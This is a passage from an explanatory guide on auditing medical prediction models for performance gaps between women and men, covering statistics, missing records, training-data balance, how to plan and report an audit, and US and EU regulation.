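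Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm-Bonferroni method, which is less strict than the standard Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest P value with 0.05/39, the next with 0.05/38, and so on, and stops at the first P value above its threshold. Adu Bonsu uses the Romano-Wolf method, which resamples patients to account for overlap between groups such as "women" and "women over 80". None of these methods helps if an auditor looks through the results first and tests only the gaps that stand out. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing subgroups this way.

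Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox also uses a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to estimate how large a gap chance would produce. A simple version underestimates these gaps when the event is rarer in women. In the invented cohort, shuffling sex would leave about 80 cases among the 1,000 people labelled women, instead of 40. If sensitivity were equal in both sexes, the test would give a false positive about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The toolbox avoids this by dividing each gap, observed or shuffled, by its own standard error.

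### Borrowing information from other groups

Groups shrink quickly when an audit combines sex with other characteristics. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and six Hispanic women over 80. In Adu Bonsu's study of deaths in intensive care, 75% of groups defined by one characteristic were large enough for the planned comparison. That share fell to 31% for groups defined by two characteristics and to zero for groups defined by three.

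Herlihy and colleagues estimate performance for all the groups in a single regression, which treats each group's result as the sum of effects for sex, age and race, plus effects for particular combinations of them. A penalty pulls the effects towards zero unless the data support them. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can then draw on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. These estimates were considerably more accurate than those calculated separately for each group, especially for small groups.

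The gain in precision comes at the cost of some bias towards the other groups. The usual measure of total error combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

An analyst could estimate women's sensitivity in the invented cohort as the midpoint between the women's own result and the result for all patients. If the true sensitivity is 80% in both sexes, this reduces the typical error from 6.3 to 3.9 points. If it is 80% in men and 65% in women, the typical error is still nearly 8 points, and the estimated gap averages 9 points instead of the true 15. A method that sets the amount of pooling from the data, as Herlihy and colleagues' does, should do better, but 40 female cases are too few to estimate that amount well.

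Pooling can pull women's results towards men's and hide part of the gap the audit is meant to find, so it is more useful for small groups such as women over 80 than for the main comparison between women and men. Combining data from several hospitals avoids this problem by adding female cases. If each hospital had 40 such cases, seven hospitals would have enough to estimate women's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, provided the model performed similarly in all of them.

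## Where a measured gap between the sexes comes from

Testing a model on more patients can show that a gap between women and men is real, but not why it exists. The hospital may have recorded the outcome less completely in one sex, or the predictors may be less informative for one sex. The women and men may differ in age, severity of illness or hospital, or the developers may have trained the model on too few women. Several of these causes can be present at once, and an auditor needs different data to detect each.

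### Events that nobody recorded

So far, the invented cohort's records have been complete. Now suppose that 60 of the 1,000 women had the event but the hospital recorded the event for only 40 of them. Against the true outcomes, the model still has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate, so it flags 48 of the 60 women who had the event and 94 of the 940 who did not. Its true PPV is 48/142 = 34%.

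If the missing events are unrelated to the score, the hospital recorded two-thirds of the flagged events (32 of 48) and two-thirds of the unflagged ones (8 of 12). Measured PPV is 32/142 = 23%, because the auditor has only the records and so counts 16 correctly flagged women as false positives. The measured PPV gap is +25 percentage points, while the true gap is +13. Measured sensitivity is 32/40 = 80%, the same as the true value. Measured AUROC is 0.92, only slightly below the true value of 0.93.

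However, whether an event is missed is often related to the patient's score. Doctors order tests for patients who look ill, and the facts that worry a doctor tend to raise a model's score too. The link is stronger if the score itself prompts the test. In every scenario in the table, 60 women have the event, but which of these events the hospital finds varies.

| Events in the records | Flagged events recorded | Unflagged events recorded | Measured sensitivity | Measured false positive rate | Measured PPV |
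|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 48 of 48 | 12 of 12 | 80% | 10.0% | 34% |
| 40, unrelated to the score | 32 of 48 | 8 of 12 | 80% | 11.5% | 23% |
| 40, mostly in flagged women | 38 of 48 | 2 of 12 | 95% | 10.8% | 27% |
| 40, including all the unflagged ones | 28 of 48 | 12 of 12 | 70% | 11.9% | 20% |

When the hospital records mostly flagged events, the model appears to catch 95% of cases in women, because most of the events it missed were never recorded. The opposite pattern could arise if doctors blamed women's symptoms on chronic illnesses that also raise the score. Measured PPV equals true PPV multiplied by the share of flagged events that the hospital recorded, so missing events can only lower measured PPV, but they can raise or lower measured sensitivity.

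To find missing events, someone has to check patients who have no recorded event. Starting with flagged patients takes the least work. If recording is unrelated to the score, 110 flagged women have no recorded event, and testing them or reviewing their notes would reveal that 16 (15%) had one. The same check in men would show whether records are less complete for women. Events in unflagged women are harder to find. Even if the hospital missed ten of the 12 events in this group, a random sample of 200 unflagged women without a recorded event would include only about two of the ten.

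Incomplete records can also distort the model itself. A model trained on these records could predict an average risk of 4% in women and look perfectly calibrated, although the true average is 6%. Incomplete records can also lead to a poorly chosen threshold. Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, simulated wrong labels for breast density in mammograms from one manufacturer's machines. Sensitivity for those mammograms was 90% when the threshold came from correctly labelled images, but 52% when it came from images with the biased labels.

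Developers often count patients who were never tested for a disease as not having it. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines the effects of this practice when testing rates differ between groups. A lower testing rate may be justified if a group is at lower risk. "Undertesting" means that doctors test one group less often than another even though both have the same risk.

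Chang, Sjoding and Wiens show that undertesting one group creates no AUROC gap if the groups have the same predictors and the same relation between predictors and disease. In their simulations, undertesting the higher-risk group widened the difference in AUROC, while undertesting the lower-risk group produced a difference of at most 0.01. The difference also grew when the predictors were related to the disease differently in each group. Equal AUROCs are therefore not evidence that the records are equally complete, because if the event is rarer in women, undertesting them may produce little difference in AUROC unless their disease also presents differently.

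### Heart damage after surgery

*Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* (Sailer, Sari-Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts damage to the heart muscle after operations on other parts of the body. The damage often causes no symptoms, so doctors find it only if they measure troponin in the blood. At a German university hospital, women accounted for 46% of the operations followed by a troponin test but only 42% of those with heart damage. The researchers could not tell whether women had less damage or doctors detected less of it.

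The paper's counts make it possible to calculate how often each sex had the test.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical cases at the hospital | 130,813 | 166,115 |
| Troponin test after surgery | 5,290 (4.0%) | 4,534 (2.7%) |
| Heart damage, as a share of those tested | 1,624 (30.7%) | 1,180 (26.0%) |
| Heart damage, if untested patients count as unharmed | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Men had the test about 1.5 times as often as women. This does not prove that women were undertested, because guidelines tie the test to age, heart disease and the risk of the operation, and the counts do not adjust for these. Among tested patients, heart damage was 1.2 times as common in men as in women. Counting untested patients as unharmed would raise that ratio to 1.7, because men were tested more often. Sailer and colleagues avoided this error by including only tested patients.

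Heart damage was less common among tested women than among tested men. It should have been more common if doctors needed a stronger reason to test a woman. This is weak evidence against undertesting of women, because the average over all tested patients is a poor guide to the borderline ones. The hospital also used the same troponin limit, 40 ng/L, for both sexes.

Using the same troponin limit for both sexes probably misses more heart damage in women. *Sex Differences in Cardiac Troponin I and T* reports lower troponin concentrations in women than in men among 19,501 people from the general population. According to *Cardiac Biomarkers and the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction in Women*, the upper limit of the normal range is up to twice as high in men. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* reports that when doctors used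 a separate limit for each sex, the additional patients they identified with heart damage included five times as many women as men. The proportion identified with damage became the same in both sexes. However, later heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths did not fall substantially in either sex, and women remained less likely than men to receive treatment.

To settle the question for surgery, a hospital would have to measure troponin in every patient above a set level of risk and keep the concentrations, so that researchers could apply both a shared limit and separate limits for women and men. Sailer and colleagues found only minor differences in their model's performance between the sexes, but they measured performance against the same records, so this result cannot show whether damage in women is missing from those records.

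Studies of other conditions differ on which sex is tested more. *Prognostic significance of troponin level in 3121 patients presenting with atrial fibrillation* reports that women were less likely than men to have coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, even after adjustment for other differences. *Sex-specific temporal trends in incidence and prevalence of chronic kidney disease* reports that in Denmark in 2021, 52% of women and 43% of men had a blood test for creatinine, which indicates how well the kidneys work. For a urine test that detects kidney damage, the figures were 14% of women and 15% of men.

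Diagnoses may be recorded at different rates in women and men even when both are tested equally. *Sex and gender differences in the management of chronic kidney disease* describes more than 200,000 Swedish adults with reduced kidney function, 55% of them women. Creatinine testing differed little by sex, but only 3.4% of the women had a recorded diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, compared with 6.9% of the men. If a developer used these diagnoses to define the event, women would make up about 38% of the cases instead of 55%. A hospital that stores blood results can check for this by defining the event once from diagnoses and once from blood results.

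Unequal treatment can also change how often the event truly happens, for example if more men than women receive a preventive drug. O'Malley (2026), in *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders*, found a significant treatment difference in 25 of 29 case series that adjusted for other factors. The review included only research that measured such differences, so it does not show how common they are across medicine.

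### Predictors that carry less information in one sex

Unequal testing cannot explain a gap if everyone is tested. In *Performance of Current Chronic Kidney Disease Screening Criteria in Women and Men*, Vosters, Stel and colleagues (2025) measured kidney function in 9,046 men and 12,384 women in Amsterdam. They then checked how well the three criteria for screening in international guidelines (high blood pressure, diabetes or cardiovascular disease) identified people with chronic kidney disease.

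| Kidney screening criteria | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of kidney disease | 5.5% | 6.3% | −0.8 points |
| Sensitivity | 84.2% | 66.3% | +17.9 points |
| False positive rate | 46.4% | 41.9% | +4.5 points |
| PPV (calculated from the rows above) | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.75 (0.73 to 0.77) | 0.64 (0.62 to 0.66) | +0.11 |

Among people with kidney disease, the criteria missed a third of the women and a sixth of the men. Comparing PPV would not have revealed this difference, because the disease was slightly more common in women. A smaller share of women than men had high blood pressure (35% compared with 41%), which lowers both sensitivity and the false positive rate in women. But under the bell-curve assumption, the average case and non-case are 1.09 standard deviations apart in men and 0.63 in women, so a simple downward shift in women does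 not explain the gap.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that these three conditions are less informative about kidney disease in women. Poorly chosen weights do not explain it either, because the AUROCs come from regressions that Vosters and colleagues fitted separately in women and men, so each sex had the weights that suited it best. Age is unlikely to explain it, since the average was 45 in men and 44 in women, with the same spread. Adding obesity for both sexes and low education for women hardly changed the AUROCs. The researchers had no data on two other recommended criteria, a family history of kidney disease and a previous acute kidney injury, which might have narrowed the gap.

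The definition of the disease could still explain part of the difference. One of its two tests divides the albumin in a urine sample by the creatinine. *Sex Differences in the Cardiovascular Significance of Albuminuria in Type 2 Diabetes* points out that many women excrete less creatinine, so their ratio is higher for the same amount of albumin. Using the same limit for both sexes may therefore count some women as cases but not men with the same amount of albumin, and the screening criteria would be unlikely to identify these women. Vosters and colleagues also used only one sample per person. Taking repeated samples and measuring albumin excretion directly over 24 hours would show how much of the gap remains.

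Blood tests for liver disease may also be less informative in women, but the evidence is weaker. The Indian Liver Patient Dataset, which many developers use, contains 441 men and 142 women. Over 100 random splits of the data, models trained on it had an average sensitivity 3 to 24 percentage points higher in men than in women, depending on the type of model. The false positive rate was also higher in men, so generally higher scores in men could explain part of the gap. Albumin ranked higher among the predictors of disease in men, and two liver enzymes ranked higher in women. With only about 43 women in each test set, such differences could easily be due to chance.

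An analyst can test whether the predictors are less informative in women by training one model on women and another on men, with the same numbers of cases and non-cases in each. If the women's model still has a lower AUROC after adjustment for patient mix, the predictors are probably less informative in women. If adding a new measurement raises AUROC mainly in women, the original predictors lacked information that mattered more for them.

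### Age, severity and hospital

A model can treat similar women and men alike and still show a gap between the sexes, because the women and men in the data differ. Suppose the model had caught only 28 of the 40 cases in women, and detects severe disease more easily than mild disease.

| | Men with the event | Flagged | Women with the event | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 150 | 135 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
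| Mild disease | 50 | 25 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| All | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 | 28 (70%) |

The overall gap is +10 points, yet there is no gap among patients with severe disease or among those with mild disease. Standardization puts this into one number by applying the men's mix of severity to the women's results:

standardized sensitivity in women = sum over groups of (share of men's cases in the group × women's sensitivity in the group)

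The weighted average for women is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, the same as in men. With 20 women in each group, the margin of error is about ±11 points, so there could still be a sizeable gap in either direction.

Standardization helps explain a gap but does not remove it, since the model still misses 30% of the women's cases. An auditor should also consider why severity differs. If women reach hospital later because doctors dismissed their symptoms, adjusting for severity would hide an effect of unequal care.

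In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) studied models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The models had a higher AUROC in men on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), but a higher AUROC in women on Stanford's CheXpert dataset. A biological cause, such as breast tissue obscuring the lungs, should have the same effect in both datasets. The researchers also cropped out the lower two-fifths of each image, which removed the breasts but did not close the gap.

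Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found that chest drains explained the gap better. Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray, and the models scored images with a drain higher whether or not the lung had collapsed. In the NIH data, 49.5% of the men with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 42.8% of the women, so the men's cases were easier to identify. In CheXpert, about half the cases in each sex had a drain, but so did 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung and 14.7% of the women without one, so the men's non-cases were easier to mistake for cases.

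When Olesen and colleagues made drains equally common in the women and men of the CheXpert test set, the AUROC gap was no longer significant. They had only ten random splits of the data, so a small gap could have gone undetected. But drains, unlike breast tissue, explain why the gap reversed between datasets. Drains are difficult for an auditor to check because hospital databases seldom record them. The researchers reused hand-added labels, and they found the drains by inspecting groups of images on which the model did unusually well or badly.

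Differences between hospitals can create a gap in the same way. Suppose the false positive rate is 5% in one hospital and 15% in another, for women and men alike. If 80% of the men without the event attend the first hospital and 80% of the women without it attend the second, the combined rate is 7% in men and 13% in women. Comparing women and men within each hospital removes this gap. In the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, most differences in false positive rate persisted within hospitals, so differences between hospitals do not explain them.

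### Few women in the training data

The best-known experiment on training data is *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained neural networks to detect 14 conditions on chest X-rays and varied the share of women's images from 0% to 100%, keeping the total number the same. AUROC was lower in whichever sex had fewer images. When a sex supplied a quarter of the images, its average AUROC was significantly lower than when it supplied half. Networks trained on equal numbers performed about as well for each sex as networks trained on that sex alone.

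Later experiments show that the sex balance of the training data explains only part of the gap. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with one image per patient, this balance strongly affected the results for some diseases. For a collapsed lung in the NIH data, however, men had the higher AUROC even when every training image came from a woman. Large gaps for this condition appeared only when the researchers tested on NIH images, whichever dataset they had used for training, which suggests that the cause was in the test images.

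Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a rule that predicts when balancing subgroups in the training data helps. They retrained the last layer of trained networks on 11 mixes of two groups, from 0% to 100% of one group. The groups differed by sex, age or ethnicity, or by a technical feature such as the direction of an X-ray. Accuracy in older patients was the same whether or not the retraining data included them, but accuracy on skin images from one source fell by almost ten percentage points when the retraining data included none from that source.

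The researchers propose that the mix of the two groups in the data matters when a network represents patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on their group. They measured this difference with the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. They proved that if the distance is at most ε, changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. In two large chest X-ray models, the distance between women and men was small compared with the distances for technical features. Balancing the data by sex had little effect, while balancing by procedure or direction of view raised average accuracy by about three points.

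These results conflict with the 2020 experiment less than they may seem to. Retraining one layer leaves most of the network unchanged. Larrazabal and colleagues trained the whole network, and when Alloula and colleagues did the same, the mix had up to ten times as much effect in some tests. Extreme imbalance also does more harm than moderate imbalance. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports a large gap in favour of men when at least 95% of the training patients were men, but similar performance in both sexes with balanced data. In models of brain anatomy, *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* reports a small but significant effect, which was larger at a ratio of ten to one than at four to one.

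Without such an experiment, a male majority in the training data is weak evidence that the majority caused the gap. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.853 in men and 0.798 in women on CheXpert, and links the gap to the dataset's male majority. But Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex difference in AUROC in any of their 117 models on that dataset. In *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms*, training on equal numbers of women and men raised AUROC in women but also slightly in men. The researchers had matched the men to the women by aneurysm size, so balance alone may not explain the improvement.

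Data with equal numbers of women and men can still contain unequal numbers of cases. At the invented cohort's prevalences, 1,000 men and 1,000 women would include 100 male cases and 40 female ones. Larrazabal and colleagues used the same number of images of each disease from both sexes, but ordinary training data are not balanced this way. When cases are unbalanced, a network may learn to use sex as a clue to disease. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes a test of this on calf muscle scans, in which researchers varied how much more common artery disease was in one sex than in the other. A network could predict a patient's sex from the scan with an AUROC of 0.75 (0.52 to 0.94), almost as well as another could detect the disease (0.79). If disease is rarer in women, such a shortcut would lower the scores of all women, including those who have it.

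To test whether a gap arose because the training data included too few women, developers can vary the number of female cases and female non-cases separately, while keeping the total training set size and the test patients the same. They need to repeat each version with different random samples, because a few unusual patients can change the result when female cases are scarce. If AUROC in women stays low even when all training patients are women, the cause is probably in the predictors, the recorded outcomes or the mix of patients.

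## How to plan, run and report an audit

An auditor who chooses the threshold, the measure or the definition of the event after seeing the results can often make a gap look small or large. Auditors should therefore write down their plan before anyone calculates a result by sex. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for reporting prediction-model studies, asks researchers to state where readers can find the study protocol, or that there was none.

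### What to settle before seeing the results

An audit plan starts with the decision the model supports and the harm each kind of error does. A flag that leads to a blood test and a flag that leads to surgery need different thresholds, even for the same disease. Van Calster and colleagues derive the threshold by comparing these harms. For ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, a threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. A threshold of 40% means accepting up to three unnecessary operations for every two on malignant tumours. Where clinicians disagree this much, an auditor can name one main threshold and repeat the analysis at both ends of the range.

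Developers often use a statistical rule instead and choose the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, as Eko did for its stethoscope software. Van Calster and colleagues object that this rule treats the two as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine, and that it implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence. In the invented cohort, if the predicted risks were correct, the rule would give a threshold of 10% for men and 4% for women. The hospital would then flag women at less than half the risk at which it flags men, without any medical reason.

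The plan also fixes who is in the audit and what counts as an event. The patients should be those the hospital will use the model on, and none of them should have contributed to its training data. One measure should be primary, so that the main conclusion rests on a single test. For the invented cohort, a plan could look like this:

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to refer the patient for a further test |
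| Harm of errors | One missed case is as bad as 5.7 unnecessary referrals |
| Population | All adults the model scored in one year, one record per patient |
| Event | Disease confirmed within 30 days, by the same test and limit in both sexes |
| Threshold | Predicted risk of 15%, for women and men |
| Primary measure | Gap in sensitivity |
| Largest acceptable gap | 10 percentage points in either direction |

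Sensitivity is the primary measure here because a missed case is the more serious error and a flag gives patients access to help. A hospital that wanted to know whether the predictors work equally well in both sexes would choose AUROC.

The margin, meaning the largest acceptable gap in sensitivity, needs a justification that clinicians can dispute, and it helps to express it as a number of patients. If 40 in every 1,000 women have the disease, a sensitivity 10 percentage points lower in women than in men means four more missed cases per 1,000 women. By the hospital's own weighting, those four missed cases are as bad as 23 unnecessary referrals. Four delayed diagnoses may be tolerable if the disease progresses slowly and patients return within months, but not if the patients are having heart attacks. A margin of 10 points is not justified just because the data cannot support a narrower one.

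Instead of setting a maximum gap between the sexes, an audit can set a minimum level for each sex, as Matos and colleagues favour. But Van Calster and colleagues point out that a minimum sensitivity such as "at least 90%" can require very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence. In the invented cohort, 80% sensitivity corresponds to an actual risk of 15% in men and 6.2% in women. A hospital that sets a minimum sensitivity should therefore also state how many false positives it will accept to reach it.

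### Counting cases and checking the data

Counting the cases in each sex takes a few minutes and can show that an audit will be inconclusive. With 40 female cases, the invented cohort is too small to show that sensitivity differs by less than 10 percentage points between women and men. If the cohort is one year's patients and true sensitivity is 80% in both sexes, the hospital would need a little over four years of data for an 80% chance of showing this. It could wait, combine its data with other hospitals' or go ahead with the audit and say in the plan that it can detect only large gaps. Matos and colleagues list sample size among the unresolved problems in evaluating fairness, along with the lack of confidence intervals for most fairness metrics.

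An auditor should report how many patients of each sex had no score or no known outcome, and how much these patients could change the gap between women and men. Suppose the model flagged 32 of the 40 women it scored who had the event, and ten more women had the event but lacked a blood result that the model needs. Leaving out the ten gives a sensitivity of 32/40 = 80%. Counting them as missed gives 32/50 = 64%, which better describes what happened if the hospital did nothing else to find them. If the model had scored all ten, sensitivity would have been between 64% and 84%.

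*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging how trustworthy a prediction-model study is, includes useful questions for the remaining checks. One is whether researchers defined and assessed the predictors and outcomes similarly for all participants. For a comparison by sex, the auditor needs to find out which tests established the event, how often women and men were tested, and whether the cut-offs differed by sex. Another question is whether researchers who balanced cases and non-cases for training left the evaluation data unbalanced, since PPV and calibration measured in balanced data do not apply to a clinic.

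### Estimating the gaps and running the planned checks

For any model, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks of cases and non-cases. An audit by sex needs each of these for women and men separately. The plot of predicted risks is especially useful because its four curves (female cases, male cases, female non-cases and male non-cases) directly show any shift in women's scores. The auditor also reports sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV at the hospital's threshold, and gives a confidence interval for every value and every difference between the sexes.

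Expected calibration error, a common calibration measure, is unsuitable for this comparison. It groups patients into bands by predicted risk and averages the gap between predicted and observed risk across the bands. When a band has few patients, the two can differ by chance alone. Sutariya and Petersen warn that the measure therefore changes with sample size even when calibration is identical. In the invented cohort, it would tend to make the model look worse calibrated in women because there are half as many women as men.

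Sutariya and Petersen also give an example of why an audit should report prevalence with every result. They trained a network to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign and compared its performance across groups of patients. Accuracy differed significantly between groups, but the differences mostly followed how common cancer was in each group. None of the differences in AUROC was significant.

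The planned checks come after the main estimate and do not replace it. They might include:

- the gap within each hospital, age band and level of severity
- the gap at the lowest and highest thresholds clinicians would accept
- the gap with unscored patients counted as missed
- a review of the notes of flagged patients with no recorded event, in both sexes.

Anything the auditor thinks of after seeing the results can go in the report too, labelled as exploratory.

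### A completed report for the invented cohort

The table uses the values derived in earlier sections and adds the missing intervals. Gaps are men minus women.

| Measure | Men (95% interval) | Women (95% interval) | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 1,000 | |
| Cases | 200 | 40 | |
| Patients without a score or outcome | 0 | 0 | |
| Prevalence | 10% (9 to 11) | 4% (3 to 5) | +6 points (+4 to +8) |
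| AUROC | 0.93 (0.91 to 0.95) | 0.93 (0.87 to 0.99) | 0.00 (−0.06 to +0.06) |
| Sensitivity (primary) | 80% (74 to 85) | 80% (65 to 90) | 0 points (−14 to +14) |
| False positive rate | 10% (9 to 11) | 10% (8 to 12) | 0 points (−2 to +2) |
| PPV | 47% (42 to 52) | 25% (18 to 33) | +22 points (+13 to +31) |
| PPV if prevalence were 10% in both | 47% (43 to 51) | 47% (41 to 53) | 0 points (−7 to +7) |
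| Observed-to-expected ratio* | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.14) | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.74) | +0.45 (+0.24 to +0.66) |
| Net benefit at 15%* | 0.064 (0.052 to 0.076) | 0.015 (0.004 to 0.027) | Not comparable |
| Calibration curve | Not available | Not available | |
| Sensitivity gap adjusted for age, severity and hospital | | | Not available |

The rows with an asterisk depend on the earlier assumptions that scores follow bell curves and that predicted risks are correct in men. A real hospital would calculate these rows and the calibration curve from its patients' scores. The adjusted gap can't be calculated here because it requires patient information that the cohort does not include. The table shows no gap for net benefit because that measure is suited to comparing policies within one sex, not between the sexes.

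The primary result is inconclusive, but the audit still shows that the predicted risks are much too high for women. Forty cases are too few to estimate sensitivity well, though they are enough to detect an error this large. An auditor who read only the rows for AUROC, sensitivity and false positive rate would have missed it.

### Wording the conclusion

A conclusion should state the measure, the threshold and the patients, and compare the interval with the margin. Reporting "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small study can miss a large gap. In the first two examples, a larger audit includes 800 male and 400 female cases.

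If the data show a gap:

> At the 15% threshold, the model flagged 640 of 800 men with the event (80%) and 240 of 400 women with the event (60%). Sensitivity is 20 points higher in men (95% confidence interval 14 to 26), which exceeds the plan's 10-point margin. At a prevalence of 4%, the model misses eight more cases per 1,000 women than it would at the men's sensitivity. The false positive rate is also lower in women (3% compared with 10%) and AUROC is 0.93 in both sexes, so the lower sensitivity in women is more likely due to lower scores than to poorer ranking.

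If the data rule out a gap larger than the margin:

> At the 15% threshold, the model flagged 640 of the 800 men who had the event (80%) and 312 of the 400 women who had it (78%). The difference in sensitivity (men minus women) is +2 percentage points (90% confidence interval −2 to +6). The whole interval is within the plan's 10-point margin, so sensitivity is equivalent by that standard. This conclusion does not cover calibration or other thresholds.

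If the data are too few to tell, as in the invented cohort:

> At the 15% threshold, the model flagged 160 of 200 men with the event and 32 of 40 women, a sensitivity of 80% in both sexes. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −14 to +14 points. The data are compatible with equal sensitivity and with a gap larger than the 10-point margin in either direction. The hospital will repeat the analysis when it has four more years of data.

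Some results fall between these. In the ankle study by Hwang and colleagues, the interval for the sensitivity gap ran from +5 to +58 points. This is evidence of a gap, but it doesn't establish that the gap is larger than 10 points. A very large study can produce an interval that excludes zero but lies entirely within the margin. The right conclusion is then that a difference exists but is smaller than the hospital considers important.

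### What the reporting guidelines ask about subgroups

TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items and applies to both regression and machine learning. Several items concern differences between groups of patients, and the right-hand column shows how they apply to sex.

| Topic | What TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to report | What this means for women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Known health inequalities between groups | Whether one sex tends to get a diagnosis later |
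| Data preparation | Whether cleaning and quality checks were similar across groups | How many records each step removed in each sex |
| Outcome | Whether the method of assessment was consistent across groups | Who had which test, and with what limit |
| Sample size | How they arrived at it and why it is sufficient | Number of cases in each sex and the gap they can detect |
| Missing data | How they handled it and why they left out any data | Patients without a score or outcome, by sex |
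| Performance | Estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Every measure in each sex |
| Model updating | Any recalibration, overall or for particular groups | Whether they adjusted the predictions for one sex |
| Interpretation | Fairness, in the light of the objectives and earlier studies | Whether a gap matters for the decision |

The checklist leaves much to the researchers' judgment. It gives "sociodemographic" as an example of a key subgroup but does not name sex in the performance item, and it does not require a confidence interval for the difference in performance between women and men. A study could satisfy the sample size item with enough cases overall but very few in women. The separate checklist for abstracts has no item on subgroups, so a doctor who reads only the abstract may not learn that a model does worse in one sex.

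TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, and Collins and colleagues stress that it is not a tool for judging quality. PROBAST+AI is designed for that, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Reviewers use the answers to rate concern as low, high or unclear. None of the 34 questions is directly about whether performance differs between groups. Instead, Moons and colleagues address fairness in the guidance on the questions, such as those on whether the data are representative. They warn that unrepresentative data can make estimates for particular subgroups misleading.

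Moons and colleagues also distinguish bias, a systematic error in the estimate, from imprecision, which comes from a small sample. A study with 40 female cases can have a low risk of bias and still be nearly useless for judging sensitivity in women. Readers should therefore check the width of the confidence interval for women as well as the risk-of-bias rating. Moons and colleagues add that exploratory analysis of a dataset may not reveal unfairness and that the final test comes when hospitals use the model.

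*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) provides the relevant checklist for studies that compare an AI test, such as software that reads X-rays, with a reference standard. It extends the 2015 STARD checklist, which already asked researchers to report any analyses of how accuracy varies, such as a comparison by sex, and to say which were planned and which were exploratory. The 2015 checklist did not require a comparison by sex.

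*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) introduces a score for how completely studies follow the TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist, which should make it easier to compare medical fields. Windecker and colleagues found some information on sex subgroups for 29% of devices, but they used public summaries, and manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than those summaries show.

### What US and European rules require

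In the United States, the duty on hospitals comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination, including by sex, in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied this to "patient care decision support tools", which include both neural networks and paper scoring charts. Hospitals had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use sex, race, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated the rule's extension to gender identity, but not its ban on discrimination between women and men.

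The rule sets no measure, sample size or acceptable gap. Its duty to identify tools depends on a model's inputs, not its performance. That duty clearly covers a risk formula with sex as an input, but it may not cover a network that takes only a scan, even if the network can infer sex from the image, as Sybil can. The general ban on discrimination applies to both, so a hospital that audits only models with sex as an input could miss a problem it is responsible for.

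In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices report performance in subgroups, including by sex. Such guidance states the agency's expectations and is not binding. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, the topics the agency will complete if resources allow. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI was again among the priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which suggests that the draft was not yet final.

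The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that let a manufacturer make pre-authorised changes to an AI device without a new application each time. An update can shift scores in one sex while overall performance stays the same. An audit report should therefore name the software version, and the hospital should repeat the audit after a significant update.

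The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit about groups of patients. It classes AI as high-risk if the software is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to unlawful discrimination. Their technical documentation must give the accuracy for the specific groups the system is meant for, and the instructions for users must include performance in those groups "when appropriate". The Act does not define an acceptable difference in performance between women and men, and a manufacturer could argue that results by sex are not appropriate for its device.

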